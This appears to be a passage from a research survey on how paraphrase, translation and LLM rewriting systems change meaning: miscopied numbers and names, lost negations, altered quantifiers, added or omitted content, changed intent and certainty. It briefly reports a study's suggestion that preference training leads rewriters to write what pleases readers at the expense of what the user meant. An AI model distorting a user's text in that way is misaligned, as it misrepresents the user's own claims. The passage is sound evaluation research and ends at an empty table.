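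The studies also test differently for changes of meaning. Arefin and Hammad told Claude to remove personal details and replace specific references, such as the names of television programmes, with general ones. Their judges had to summarize the "core context" of each version in a sentence and say whether it was intact. A rewrite could leave out any mention of the user's family and favourite programme and still pass, though it would fail a test of mutual entailment. The scale in *AgentRobustBench* is closer to a label test, because its second-best score allows a small loss of information as long as the correct use of the tool stays the same. None of the studies in the table reports changes in certainty as a separate category.

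The judge can change the rate by a factor of three, even when the text, the prompt and the test stay the same. GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of 250 rewrites and Gemini rejected 8.0% of the same 250, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. At least 14 of the rewrites that Gemini rejected must have passed with GPT-4.1. The study also gives the average of the two rates, 5.2%, but without human judgements of the same rewrites there is no reason to trust the average more than either judge.

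Human judges also differ, though usually by less. Vahtola and colleagues' four annotators rejected between 12.8% and 17.9% of the pairs. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, agreement on whether an output was valid depended heavily on the kind of change. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 and 0.92 for the two models' preposition changes but only 0.23 and 0.16 for their synonym changes. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, but some were about meaning. For example, one annotator accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a rewording of "missed a lot of work" and the other did not. The rates of 9.5% and 20% for synonyms are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

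### How little a small sample fixes

Suppose that a developer checks 50 outputs and finds 10 that changed the meaning. The observed rate is 20%, but another 50 outputs of the same generator might easily contain 6 errors or 14. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

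Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of outputs. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. With p̂ = 0.2 and n = 50, the interval for the true rate of meaning changes runs from 11% to 33%. If the developer found 100 errors in 500 outputs, the observed rate would be the same but the interval would shrink to 17–24%.

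A paraphrase generator can make errors even if a small sample contains none. *AgentRobustBench* found no shifts of intent in 50 descriptions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 7%. For the 20 adequate translations in the FRANK study, the upper limit is 16%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which outputs were sampled, not for mistakes by the judge. For the two judges of Claude's rewrites, the intervals are 1.1–5.1% and 5.2–12.0%, which don't overlap. Each describes how often that judge would reject such rewrites. The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. The 4,452 outputs in the study by Chataigner and colleagues come from only about 120 scenes, judging from the averages it reports. Several versions of one scene may share a mistake, so they contain less information than the same number of outputs from separate sources.

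### Rates, shares of failures and selected outputs

A percentage is a meaning-change rate only if the judged outputs represent what the generator normally produces. The figures from Chataigner and colleagues, Arefin and Hammad, and *AgentRobustBench* meet this condition, each for its own test and kind of text. So do those from Vahtola and colleagues, with the caveat that GPT-4 chose its own source sentences. The 17% reported by Meier and colleagues is a share of failures, not of all outputs. Other percentages come from outputs that researchers picked because they were likely to be wrong, as the organizers of the SHROOM shared task did. The share of hallucinations in such a collection depends on the selection method and would normally overstate the generator's rate.

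Selecting the best of several paraphrases can also hide errors. Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym versions passed all three checks, yet 97.5% of the scenes had at least one version that passed. Someone who needs a single good rewording, and can recognize it, would hardly notice the failures. But a perturbation set usually includes every version the generator returns, including the failures.

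## Changed numbers, names, quantifiers and negations

Some of the most damaging changes of meaning affect a single short word or digit. Writing "three" for "two" or leaving out "not" barely changes a sentence's appearance or its similarity score with the source, but can change the correct label. Machine translation researchers have tested for errors in numbers and negation separately. Their results apply directly to round-trip translation, where an error in either direction can end up in the paraphrase, and some of the causes also apply to LLM rewriters.

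### How training treats a small word

Translation and paraphrase models learn by minimizing a loss. For a source x and a target text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the usual loss is

L = −Σ_t ln P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

The loss is a sum with one term per token, and the terms are not weighted by how much each token matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit". If the model gives "did" a probability of 0.9 and "vomited" 0.1, that position adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to the loss. If it gives "tablets" 0.9 and "pills" 0.1, that position adds the same amount, even though writing "pills" would be harmless and writing "vomited" would reverse the report.

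LLM rewriters get further training on whole responses, which can penalize a paraphrase specifically for reversing the meaning. Translation models trained only on sentence pairs don't get this correction.

### Numbers and units

In *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a method from software testing. They wrote sentences with a gap for a number, filled the gaps with random numbers in 25 formats, and counted how often a translation system got the number exactly right. They tested two commercial systems and several research models between English and each of German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali.

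Plain whole numbers were the easiest to translate, but one commercial system changed "1000009" to "100009" when translating into Chinese. Numbers written out in words were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 70.8%, and "two hundred and two kg" was once translated as 220 kg. The language mattered even more than the format. Averaged over systems and formats, the pass rate from English was 99.6% into Tamil and 40.8% into Nepali, which has its own digits.

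The missing zero in "100009" probably has to do with how models split numbers. Most translation systems of the time used byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces in the training text. A common number such as "2020" may become a single token. A rare one is split into pieces that are in the vocabulary, so "1000009" might become "1000" and "009". The decoder has to produce both pieces, and no token records how many zeros the whole number contains. If the decoder follows "1000" with "09" instead of "009", it outputs "100009". Wang and colleagues suggest splitting numbers into single digits or groups of three, but they did not test this.

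Other errors arise when a system has to convert a number instead of copying it. Chinese expresses large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so "100.01 million" needs converting. Of two commercial systems, one produced 110.01 million and the other 100.1 million. Rare units of measurement also cause errors, as when "five decimetres" became "five meters" in translation from Chinese into English.

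German and English swap the roles of the comma and the point in numbers, so a round-trip paraphrase can be correct even if both translations are wrong. Both commercial systems left "9.718" unchanged when translating a sentence about a disease's reproduction number into German, where it means 9718. A correct return translation would give "9,718", a thousand times the original, but one that also failed to swap the separators would restore "9.718". This second error is realistic, since all three systems left the comma in "85,619 Stunden" (hours) unchanged when translating into English.

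An LLM rewriter that stays within English can copy most numbers, so it tends to make other kinds of error. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) inspected by hand 40 of the 129 mathematics problems that GPT-4 Turbo had reworded for the MathCheck benchmark, and found faults in four, or 10% (95% interval 4–23%). In one, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old, although many people use the two phrases interchangeably. In the original version of another, Alex weighs 2 less than 4 times Grace's weight of 125, or 498. The rewording adds an extra doubling of Grace's weight, so on the standard reading Alex weighs 998.

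Thomas and Thomas also had four language models answer the original and reworded versions of all 129 problems. They flagged a rewording if all four models solved the original but at least three failed on the new version. This test flagged four rewordings (3.1%), none of them among the four from the manual check. One changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes". The durations are equal, but all four models multiplied a rate of 10 by 30 instead of by 0.5. Thomas and Thomas attribute the errors to a unit lost in the rewording, though they may be partly due to the models.

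A program that compares numbers would not solve this. The check in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* ignores the order of the numbers, so it would accept "5 apples and 3 pears" as a paraphrase of "3 apples and 5 pears". It would also accept "4 times more than" for "4 times as old as". It would reject a correct change from 0.5 hours to 30 minutes.

Larger studies of reworded mathematics problems report higher failure rates, but they measure something broader. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that rewrite benchmark problems so that models cannot rely on memorized answers. With ITD, a method meant to keep each problem's numerical relations, the reference answer was incorrect for 10.9% of the rewritten problems from GSM8K, which are school-level, and 18.9% of those from MATH, which range up to olympiad level. Nearly all these problems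 were clear and complete, so a reader would have no reason to suspect them.

These are not rates of faulty paraphrase, because some of the methods change numbers on purpose and compute a new answer, and either step can fail. The effect on a perturbation set is similar, though, because the label stored with the text is no longer correct.

### Names

A model can change a rare name for much the same reason as a rare number. Suppose it splits the surname "Johanssen" into "Joh" and "anssen". Once the decoder has produced "Joh", the source makes "anssen" more likely, but in the training text "Joh" may have been followed far more often by "nson". If the source has little influence at that step, the model writes "Johnson", which may be the name of a real person.

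*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives a German example, for another purpose, that seems to show the same process with an ordinary noun. In the source sentence, two people did not exchange personal details (no "Personalienaustausch" took place). The best system in a translation competition wrote that there was no "exchange of personnel". "Personalien" (personal details) is rarer than "Personal" (staff) and contains it.

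It is hard to say how often paraphrase generators replace names. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) lists changed names among eleven kinds of error, along with changed dates, changed numbers and antonyms. But annotators wrote most of the errors by hand to test detectors, so the frequency of each kind reflects the design of the test.

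Medical summaries give some idea of the problem in text full of similar names. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots in stroke patients, and found hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the vessel, and 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. The study attributes these errors to the constant repetition of "left", "right" and vessel names, and to the many short segment labels, such as M1, A1 and P2. In such a report, the wrong label fits the sentence as well as the right one. The rates do not carry over to paraphrase, because a summarizer also has to select what to include.

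### Quantifiers and conditions

Words such as "every", "each", "only" and "if" determine how much a sentence claims. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o reword theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics. They told it to preserve each theorem's logical content and truth value and, for one type of rewording, to use a different connective, such as "exactly when" instead of "if and only if".

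In 7 of the 15 audited rewordings of this type (47%), GPT-4o used a two-way connective for a theorem that holds in only one direction. One theorem states that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1.

With only 15 cases, the 95% interval runs from 25% to 70%. The prompt also made the error more likely by asking for a change of connective in theorems that had no "if and only if" to replace. Everyday usage may contribute too. Someone who says "You can have dessert if you finish your vegetables" usually also means there will be no dessert otherwise, so ordinary text gives a model mixed evidence about what "if" means.

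A paraphrase can also broaden a claim without changing a quantifier. One theorem in the set, which holds in ordered number systems such as the real numbers, states that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. GPT-4o's version refers only to "a number", which includes complex numbers, and the equation fails for the imaginary unit i, where the two sides are 1 and −1. A similar change in ordinary text would turn a statement about adult patients into one about patients.

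The audit flagged 11 faulty rewordings out of about 316, and none came from the prompts that asked GPT-4o to vary a quantifier. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the method can catch claims that have become too strong but not those that have become too weak. Thomas and Thomas looked for rewordings that most models judged false, and every theorem in the set is true. If GPT-4o had turned "every natural number divides zero" into "some natural number divides zero", the result would still be true and would pass.

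Small quantifiers can also disappear when a model shortens a text. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) includes a problem in which a company "pays each of its employees $600 in a month". In the reworded version, the company pays "its employees $600 per month", which on its own could mean the total for all of them. The rest of the problem is about one employee's salary, so most readers would still understand it correctly.

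### Negation

Hossain and colleagues examined negated sentences in the output of the best systems from the 2018 and 2019 translation competitions and counted only glaring errors of meaning. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) trained their own models for German and Chinese and checked whether the negation, the words it applied to and the negated event were all correct. The table gives the error rates from both studies.

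| Direction | Study | Negations translated wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | Hossain and colleagues | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian to English | Hossain and colleagues | 11.0% |
| Russian to English | Hossain and colleagues | 8.3% |
| Chinese to English | Tang and colleagues | 8.3% |
| German to English | Hossain and colleagues | 7.5% |
| English to Chinese | Tang and colleagues | 6.6% |
| German to English | Tang and colleagues | 5.2% |
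| English to German | Tang and colleagues | 4.3% |
| Finnish to English | Hossain and colleagues | 2.7% |

Hossain and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how each language marks negation. Turkish puts a short syllable inside the verb, such as "ma" in "unut-ma-di-m" ("I have not forgotten"), and this syllable can change form. Finnish uses a separate negative verb, which is easy to identify. One Turkish sentence was advice not to run for office if you can't take criticism from voters. The translation lost the first negation, so the advice to such people became "you're a candidate for state duty".

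These rates allow a rough estimate for round trips. If the two legs fail independently and the second never repairs the first, the share of negations that survive a trip from English through German is

0.957 × 0.948 ≈ 0.907

so about 9% would go wrong. Through Chinese, the same calculation gives about 14%. The estimate is crude because the return leg translates the output of another system, which may be simpler than text by people. The figures also describe models from around 2020, and anyone using a current translation system should expect better.

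In three of the four directions that Tang and colleagues studied, the main error was a negation that simply disappeared. They suspected that the information about "not" failed to reach the decoder. To check this, they estimated how much each negation word in the source contributed to the decoder's internal state. The contributions were high throughout and barely differed between negations that the model translated and those it dropped. The decoder apparently had the information and still produced a sentence without "not". (Training pairs in which only one side contains a negation may be part of the reason.)

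Another of their tests suggests a bias toward affirmative sentences. They inserted or deleted a negation in correct Chinese translations and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct and altered versions. The model gave the correct version the higher probability in 99.0% of cases when a negation had been inserted, but in only 92.1% when one had been deleted. Length may explain some of the gap, since every additional token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1.

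Paraphrase models that work in one language also lose negations. In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, Rezaei and Blanco (2024) used T5, an older sequence-to-sequence model, fine-tuned on paraphrases by ChatGPT. They checked 100 negated sentences by hand and found that the model's first paraphrase changed the meaning of 10%. When they instead generated five paraphrases and chose the first one that had no negation, if there was one, the rate rose to 17%. A second T5 model, trained to express negated sentences in positive terms, changed the meaning of 36%.

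These rates include every change of meaning, whether or not it affected the negation. The second model sometimes deleted the negative word, so that an "unpopular central government" became "the central government". In another case, it kept the clause about the organic 30% of bone but dropped the one about the inorganic 70%.

The rise from 10% to 17% is a reason to be careful with prompts that discourage negation. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning of benchmark questions while "avoiding negations". The easiest way to remove the negation from a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" is to ask which one is a mammal, which reverses the meaning.

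### Moved and doubled negations

A paraphrase can keep every negative word and still change what is negated. The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is called its scope, and it often depends on word order. When a generator moves a clause, "not" must still apply to the same words. "The patient did not take two tablets on Monday and vomited" keeps the "not" from the source, but now means that the patient skipped the tablets and vomited. A program that only checks for "not" would accept this paraphrase.

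Tang and colleagues found a real case in which the model translated a Chinese phrase about not meeting for a week as "no one could meet for a week", moving the negation from the meeting to the people. Such errors made up less than 1% of translations in every language direction and were much rarer than dropped negations.

A related error reverses who does what to whom. When GPT-4o changed the theorem that zero divides only itself to the passive, it wrote that a natural number "is divided by zero" if and only if it is zero. In the original, zero divides the number, but the rewording describes dividing the number by zero, which is undefined. Chataigner and colleagues also report that their two models had trouble switching between active and passive, and sometimes deleted relevant content or rearranged a sentence without changing its voice.

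Antonyms create a different problem because swapping one in preserves the meaning only if the negation also changes. To replace "spare" with "spend" in "spare no expense", a translator must also remove "no". Tang and colleagues' English–Chinese model replaced the verb but kept the negation, producing a phrase meaning "not spend money to buy". In the opposite direction, it dropped the negation from a Chinese word made up of "not" and "fortunate", translating it as "fortunately" where the reference translation has "unhappily".

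Dropping one negation from a double negative also reverses its meaning. "Not uncommon" becomes either "uncommon" or "not common". Dropping both gives "common", which is much closer but slightly too strong, because something can be neither common nor uncommon. Tang and colleagues' model left the second "not" untranslated in a Chinese idiom meaning "not tall, not short", even after they split the idiom into separate characters. This omission changes the meaning from medium height to short.

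Replacing a negated adjective with its opposite can change the meaning even when the generator both removes the negation and swaps the adjective. Rezaei and Blanco give "sad" as an affirmative version of "not happy". Someone who is not happy may feel nothing in particular, so "sad" adds a claim. The difference may not matter for a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews, but it could matter for one that screens patients for depression.

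### What LLM rewriters still get wrong

On short sentences, LLM rewriters have largely stopped miscopying plain numbers and dropping a plain "not". None of the faulty rewordings in Thomas and Thomas has a miscopied digit or a missing "not", even though GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which wrote them, are now old models. The remaining errors came from relations the rewriter had to work out, such as the direction of a condition or the quantity in a comparison. Newer models reason better and probably make fewer of these errors, but it is unsafe to assume they make none.

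Long documents also leave more room for error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists mistakes that reviewers found in summaries by GPT models. One summary reported a negative examination as positive. Another called a patient a former smoker, when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. Both statements are short and fluent, so readers can detect the errors only by comparing the summaries with the original notes.

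A model that handles simple negation well can still misread double negation. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that judges whether a radiology report supports a given claim. Jev classified all 22 direct negations correctly. But when a report described fluid around the left lung (a left pleural effusion), Jev labeled it as contradicting the claim "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion". Jev also labeled "No acute osseous abnormality" in a chest report as contradicting a claim about a broken thigh bone, although a chest scan does not show the thigh. Jev does not rewrite text, but a rewriter that misread these sentences in the same way would change their meaning.

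## Added content, omitted content and changed intent

A paraphrase can change the meaning of the source by adding or omitting content, even if it copies every number, name and negation correctly. For example, a rewriter might turn "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit" into "The patient took two tablets for back pain on Monday and did not vomit", adding a plausible reason that isn't in the source. If the source is a question or a request, a paraphrase can also change what the user is asking for.

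### Why LLM rewriters add content

A language model learns from its training text which details usually occur together. Text about people taking tablets often includes the reason, so the model may add a reason when the source has none.

Developers then train LLMs on human preferences, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. People who ask a question tend to prefer a full, helpful answer to a bare one, so training favors such answers. The model may then also add content when it paraphrases a text, which is an error.

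Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, suggest a related explanation. The training rewards text that pleases people in general and gives the model no incentive to preserve what a particular user meant, so the model may learn to write whatever most readers find convincing. The researchers did not test this by comparing models with and without such training.

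A request to rephrase is also ambiguous, because someone who asks a colleague to rewrite a paragraph usually hopes for a better one. A model that treats "rephrase" as a request to improve the text may add an example, fill a gap in the argument or remove a weak point.

### Inference and invention

Some additions only spell out what readers would have concluded anyway. "My tie is the colour of the sky" can become "My tie is blue", because the writer expects readers to know what colour the sky is. The paraphrase even loses some information, since a navy tie is also blue. "My tie is blue silk" is an unsupported addition, because readers can't infer the fabric from the original.

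Many real additions are harder to classify. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from texts that people or models had rewritten to be easier to read. In one, a street that was "a hotbed of dissent" became "a place where protest marches are held". Dissent makes marches likely, but people can also dissent through speeches and pamphlets. The annotators marked this as an addition that did not preserve the main idea.

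In a medical example, a model replaced the statement that all the studies had methodological limitations with the statement that they "were of poor quality". Almost every study has some limitations, so the first statement doesn't imply the second. A classifier that flags unreliable evidence might have to give the two statements different labels.

### Essays written with an LLM

Abdulhai and colleagues first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without an LLM and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including 12 who generated none. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

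A second model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote without an LLM. For example, if 30% of the essays written without an LLM had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other group was.

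The LLM may not have caused the neutrality. The researchers randomly assigned access to it, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits but not about money, so nobody knows what the participants thought about it beforehand. The heavy users also had the model write much of their text from scratch, so the result is only weak evidence about paraphrase.

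### Essays revised by an LLM

The second experiment is closer to paraphrase. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They tried five instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

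Even a grammar edit could change the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In Claude's version, America is not ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. Claude also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the tension would last until production costs came down.

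When asked for a general revision of another essay, GPT-5 mini kept the student's overall view but not the details. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars, including that other industries would lose profits. The revision replaced all four with the remark that the technology "is imperfect and will require rigorous development and regulation", which omits the lost profits and adds a call for regulation that the student hadn't made. A classifier for whether an essay supports self-driving cars should give both versions the same label, but a classifier for economic objections should not.

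Abdulhai and colleagues don't report how often the essays' meaning changed in this way. Their main measure is how far each essay moved between draft and revision on a two-dimensional map of embeddings. To make the map, they turned each draft and revision into a vector and projected the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The students' revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

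The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. Measured with the embedding model MiniLM, the reported shifts for GPT-5 mini and Gemini were 0.04–0.05 for grammar edits and 0.24–0.35 for what the study calls "minimal" edits. The "minimal" prompt was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is a request for a full paraphrase. Abdulhai and colleagues present the larger shifts as evidence that models make large changes even when asked for small ones, but the models did make much smaller changes when the instruction was limited to grammar.

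The expert's comments also had a large effect. With another embedding model, the shift for grammar edits was 0.010–0.013 without the comments. With them, it was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the model received conflicting instructions, and some of the changes in the "grammar" edits may have been attempts to follow the expert's advice. Correcting grammar may also move an embedding slightly without changing the meaning.

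### Opposite verdicts from similar measures

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) also had LLMs polish human-written texts, but concluded that the core content was preserved. They used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro on stories, research abstracts, news articles and other texts. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts was above 0.95 in 87% of cases.

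The two studies may disagree less about the size of the change than about what to call it. For two vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Abdulhai and colleagues report a shift of 0.29 for GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edits with comments. The comparison is rough because the studies used different embedding models, and projecting vectors onto a map can shorten the distance between them. Still, a change of roughly this size counts as distortion in one study and preservation in the other.

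Neither measure can distinguish a change of style from a change of claim. If every revision moves in the same direction, the models may be pushing every essay toward the same opinion or only toward the same formal prose. But Claude's reversal of the student's reasoning mainly swaps the positions of the advantages and disadvantages, so it might hardly move the embedding.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared word frequencies in the draft and the revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and highest if the texts share no words. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2–0.3, and Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, so Claude replaced more words. But the score doesn't measure changes of meaning, since "Avoid procrastination" and its paraphrase "Stop postponing what you seek to do" would get the highest possible score.

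The models' general revisions increased the number of positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' revisions typically changed either count by less than 5%. Making a text more emotional could change its correct label in sentiment analysis even if the facts stay the same.

### Omission

Many protocols for finding errors miss omissions because they look only for content that the source doesn't support. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, defines a text as semantically consistent if the input entails everything the text says. A text that omits part of the input can still meet this definition, so Huidrom lists omission as a separate type of error.

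Most measured omission rates come from text simplification, where leaving things out is part of the task. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) compares the facts in the source with those in the output. But a good simplification removes unimportant facts and may add a definition, so a difference is an error only if it affects something important. What is important depends on the purpose of the text. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) counts a deletion as bad only if it removes something necessary to the main idea. Even so, bad deletions were by far the most common error in that study.

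Devaraj and colleagues counted omissions, additions and substitutions separately, so a single output could have all three. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of sentences and also rated whether the main idea survived. The texts came from Wikilarge, which matches sentences from Wikipedia with sentences from its Simple English edition, and Newsela, which contains news stories that professional editors rewrote for less advanced readers. The table compares the human versions with the outputs of two models. The researchers fine-tuned the first, T5, on each collection. The second, ControlTS, applies grammatical rules and then a paraphrasing model.

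| Collection | Simplified by | Any omission | Omission that loses the main idea | Any addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikilarge | People | 21.5% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Wikilarge | T5 | 17.6% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Wikilarge | ControlTS | 50.4% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Newsela | People | 83.7% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Newsela | T5 | 70.6% | 26.9% | 16.6% |

Omissions are more common than additions in every row. For T5 on Newsela, 16.6% of outputs contain additions and 70.6% contain omissions, so checking only for additions would miss the omissions.

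T5 omitted something four times as often on Newsela as on Wikilarge, probably because it was trained on the work of editors who had cut a lot. However, those editors rewrote whole articles, so a fact missing from one sentence may appear in the next. The 83.7% therefore overstates how much the articles lost.

An output's length is a rough guide to whether it omits content. On Newsela, T5's outputs without omissions were about as long as their sources. Those with minor omissions were 28% shorter on average, and those that lost the main idea were 46% shorter. But losing a short phrase can matter just as much. One source sentence allowed users to add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence dropped that phrase, so it seems to allow changes to the original document too. The annotators counted this as an omission, though the output permits more than the source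 did.

Changes of meaning may be more common in medical text. Devaraj and colleagues also examined ten paragraphs simplified by a model trained on reviews of clinical trials and their plain-language summaries. All ten left something out, and two lost the main idea. In one, "1300 amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients" became "1300 patients", with no mention of the disease. Five of the ten also contained additions. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the omission rate is 72% to 100%. Only one annotator judged the paragraphs, and a paragraph has more content to lose than a sentence.

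These models are now old, and paraphrasing does not call for deletion the way simplifying does. But a paraphrase prompt can still encourage it. When Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make a story more concise, it wrote only that "the straps binding me to the chair squeaked", omitting that the straps were leather, that the chair was wooden and that the straps held the narrator's wrists and legs. When asked to make the story clearer, it kept those details.

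### Changed intent

A task bot, a chatbot that carries out requests, has to recognize the user's intent. Suppose a user tells one, "I am not sure where my phone is", and a generator rewords this as "How can I locate any Android phone?" Turning the statement into a question is reasonable, since the user probably wants to find the phone. But the paraphrase adds "Android", which the user didn't mention, and changes "my phone" to any phone. The bot should ring the user's phone in response to the original, but give general instructions in response to the paraphrase.

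People also make such mistakes. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances*, paid crowdworkers to paraphrase 40 requests and questions for bots, and published the 6,000 results as a dataset called Para-Quality. Only 61% of the paraphrases were correct. The other 39% includes spelling mistakes, bad grammar and deliberate cheating, so it does not measure how often the meaning changed. Some workers inserted random letters into the source. Others misunderstood the task and answered the question, such as by writing "Airport to home is $50" in response to a request to estimate a taxi fare.

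The dataset also contains changes of intent. One worker reworded "Is the TV in the house off?" as "Can you turn off the TV in the house if it's on?" The original is a request for information, but the paraphrase is a request for action, and a bot that followed it might turn off a television someone was watching. Another worker turned a request for restaurant reviews into "I want to do reviews", which means the user wants to write reviews rather than read them.

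A check of grammatical form won't catch all such changes. Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues point out that a question can harmlessly become a command, as when "Are there any cafes nearby?" becomes "Find cafes nearby". The paraphrase about the television also replaces a question with a request for action. Such a change matters only if it would make the bot do something different.

Whether a paraphrase is acceptable can depend on how the bot replies. One worker reworded "Are the burglar alarms in the office malfunctioning?" as "Are the office alarms working?" Both users want to know the same thing, but if the alarms are fine, the answer to the original is "no" and the answer to the paraphrase is "yes". A bot can treat the two questions alike if it replies "The alarms are working", but not if it only says "yes" or "no".

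The same problem arose in *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2021), which collected paraphrases for troubleshooting conversations. A crowdworker changed "Do you have an open circuit?" to "Do you have a closed circuit?", so a truthful answer would send the user down the wrong branch of the flowchart. The researchers checked every paraphrase by hand and re-collected about 6% of the utterances, which had not followed the instructions.

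The omission rate for task bots is harder to judge from Para-Quality, because the software rejected any paraphrase that left out a highlighted detail, such as the name of a place. Without this check, workers could have shortened "Find cafes in Chicago" to "Find cafes".

LLMs can now replace crowdworkers for this task. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT and the open model Falcon-40B. ChatGPT's paraphrases were more varied than the workers', and classifiers trained on them were at least as robust. A classifier can learn the right pattern even if a few of its training examples have the wrong label, so some of the paraphrases may still have changed the intent.

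Errors are more likely when a bot has to distinguish similar intents. ServiceNow's *Data augmentation for intent classification with off-the-shelf large language models* describes a related method in which GPT writes new examples of an intent instead of rewording a given sentence. GPT often confused intents that were close in meaning, and it worked less well on two datasets with fine distinctions, one of them about banking. A bank's bot might have to distinguish a customer whose new card is late from one who wants to know how long delivery takes. "When will my card come?" could pass as a paraphrase of either request, and the bot could not determine which label was correct.

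## Changed certainty and drift over repeated rewriting

A rewriter can keep every fact in a text and still change how certain the text sounds. For example, it might change "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "Tiny pleural effusions are present." The second sentence entails the first, but the first doesn't entail the second, so the change is an addition under the strict test. A classifier that finds confirmed diagnoses should treat the two sentences differently, while one that finds every mention of an effusion should treat them the same.

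### Measuring a change of certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call such a change certainty distortion. Let c(x), a number from 0 to 1, be the certainty that a text x expresses. For a source x_o and a model's rewording x_M, the difference is

δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

The rate of certainty distortion over a dataset D is the share of pairs in which this difference is not zero:

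CD(D) = E[ 1[δ(x_o, x_M) ≠ 0] ]

The inner bracket is 1 if the certainty changed and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all pairs in D. Counting only positive or only negative differences gives separate rates for increases and decreases.

Measuring c is difficult. An existing classifier gave almost the same score to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something (0.997) and to a version in which they "strongly support" it (0.999). Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ directly by having GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, without telling it which was the source. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted a pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts.

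### How often certainty changes

The study used 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, 400 of which the researchers selected for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the findings as newspaper sentences and the X-ray sentences in simpler language. The table shows the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed and, for each field, the number of increases per decrease over both tasks.

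| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
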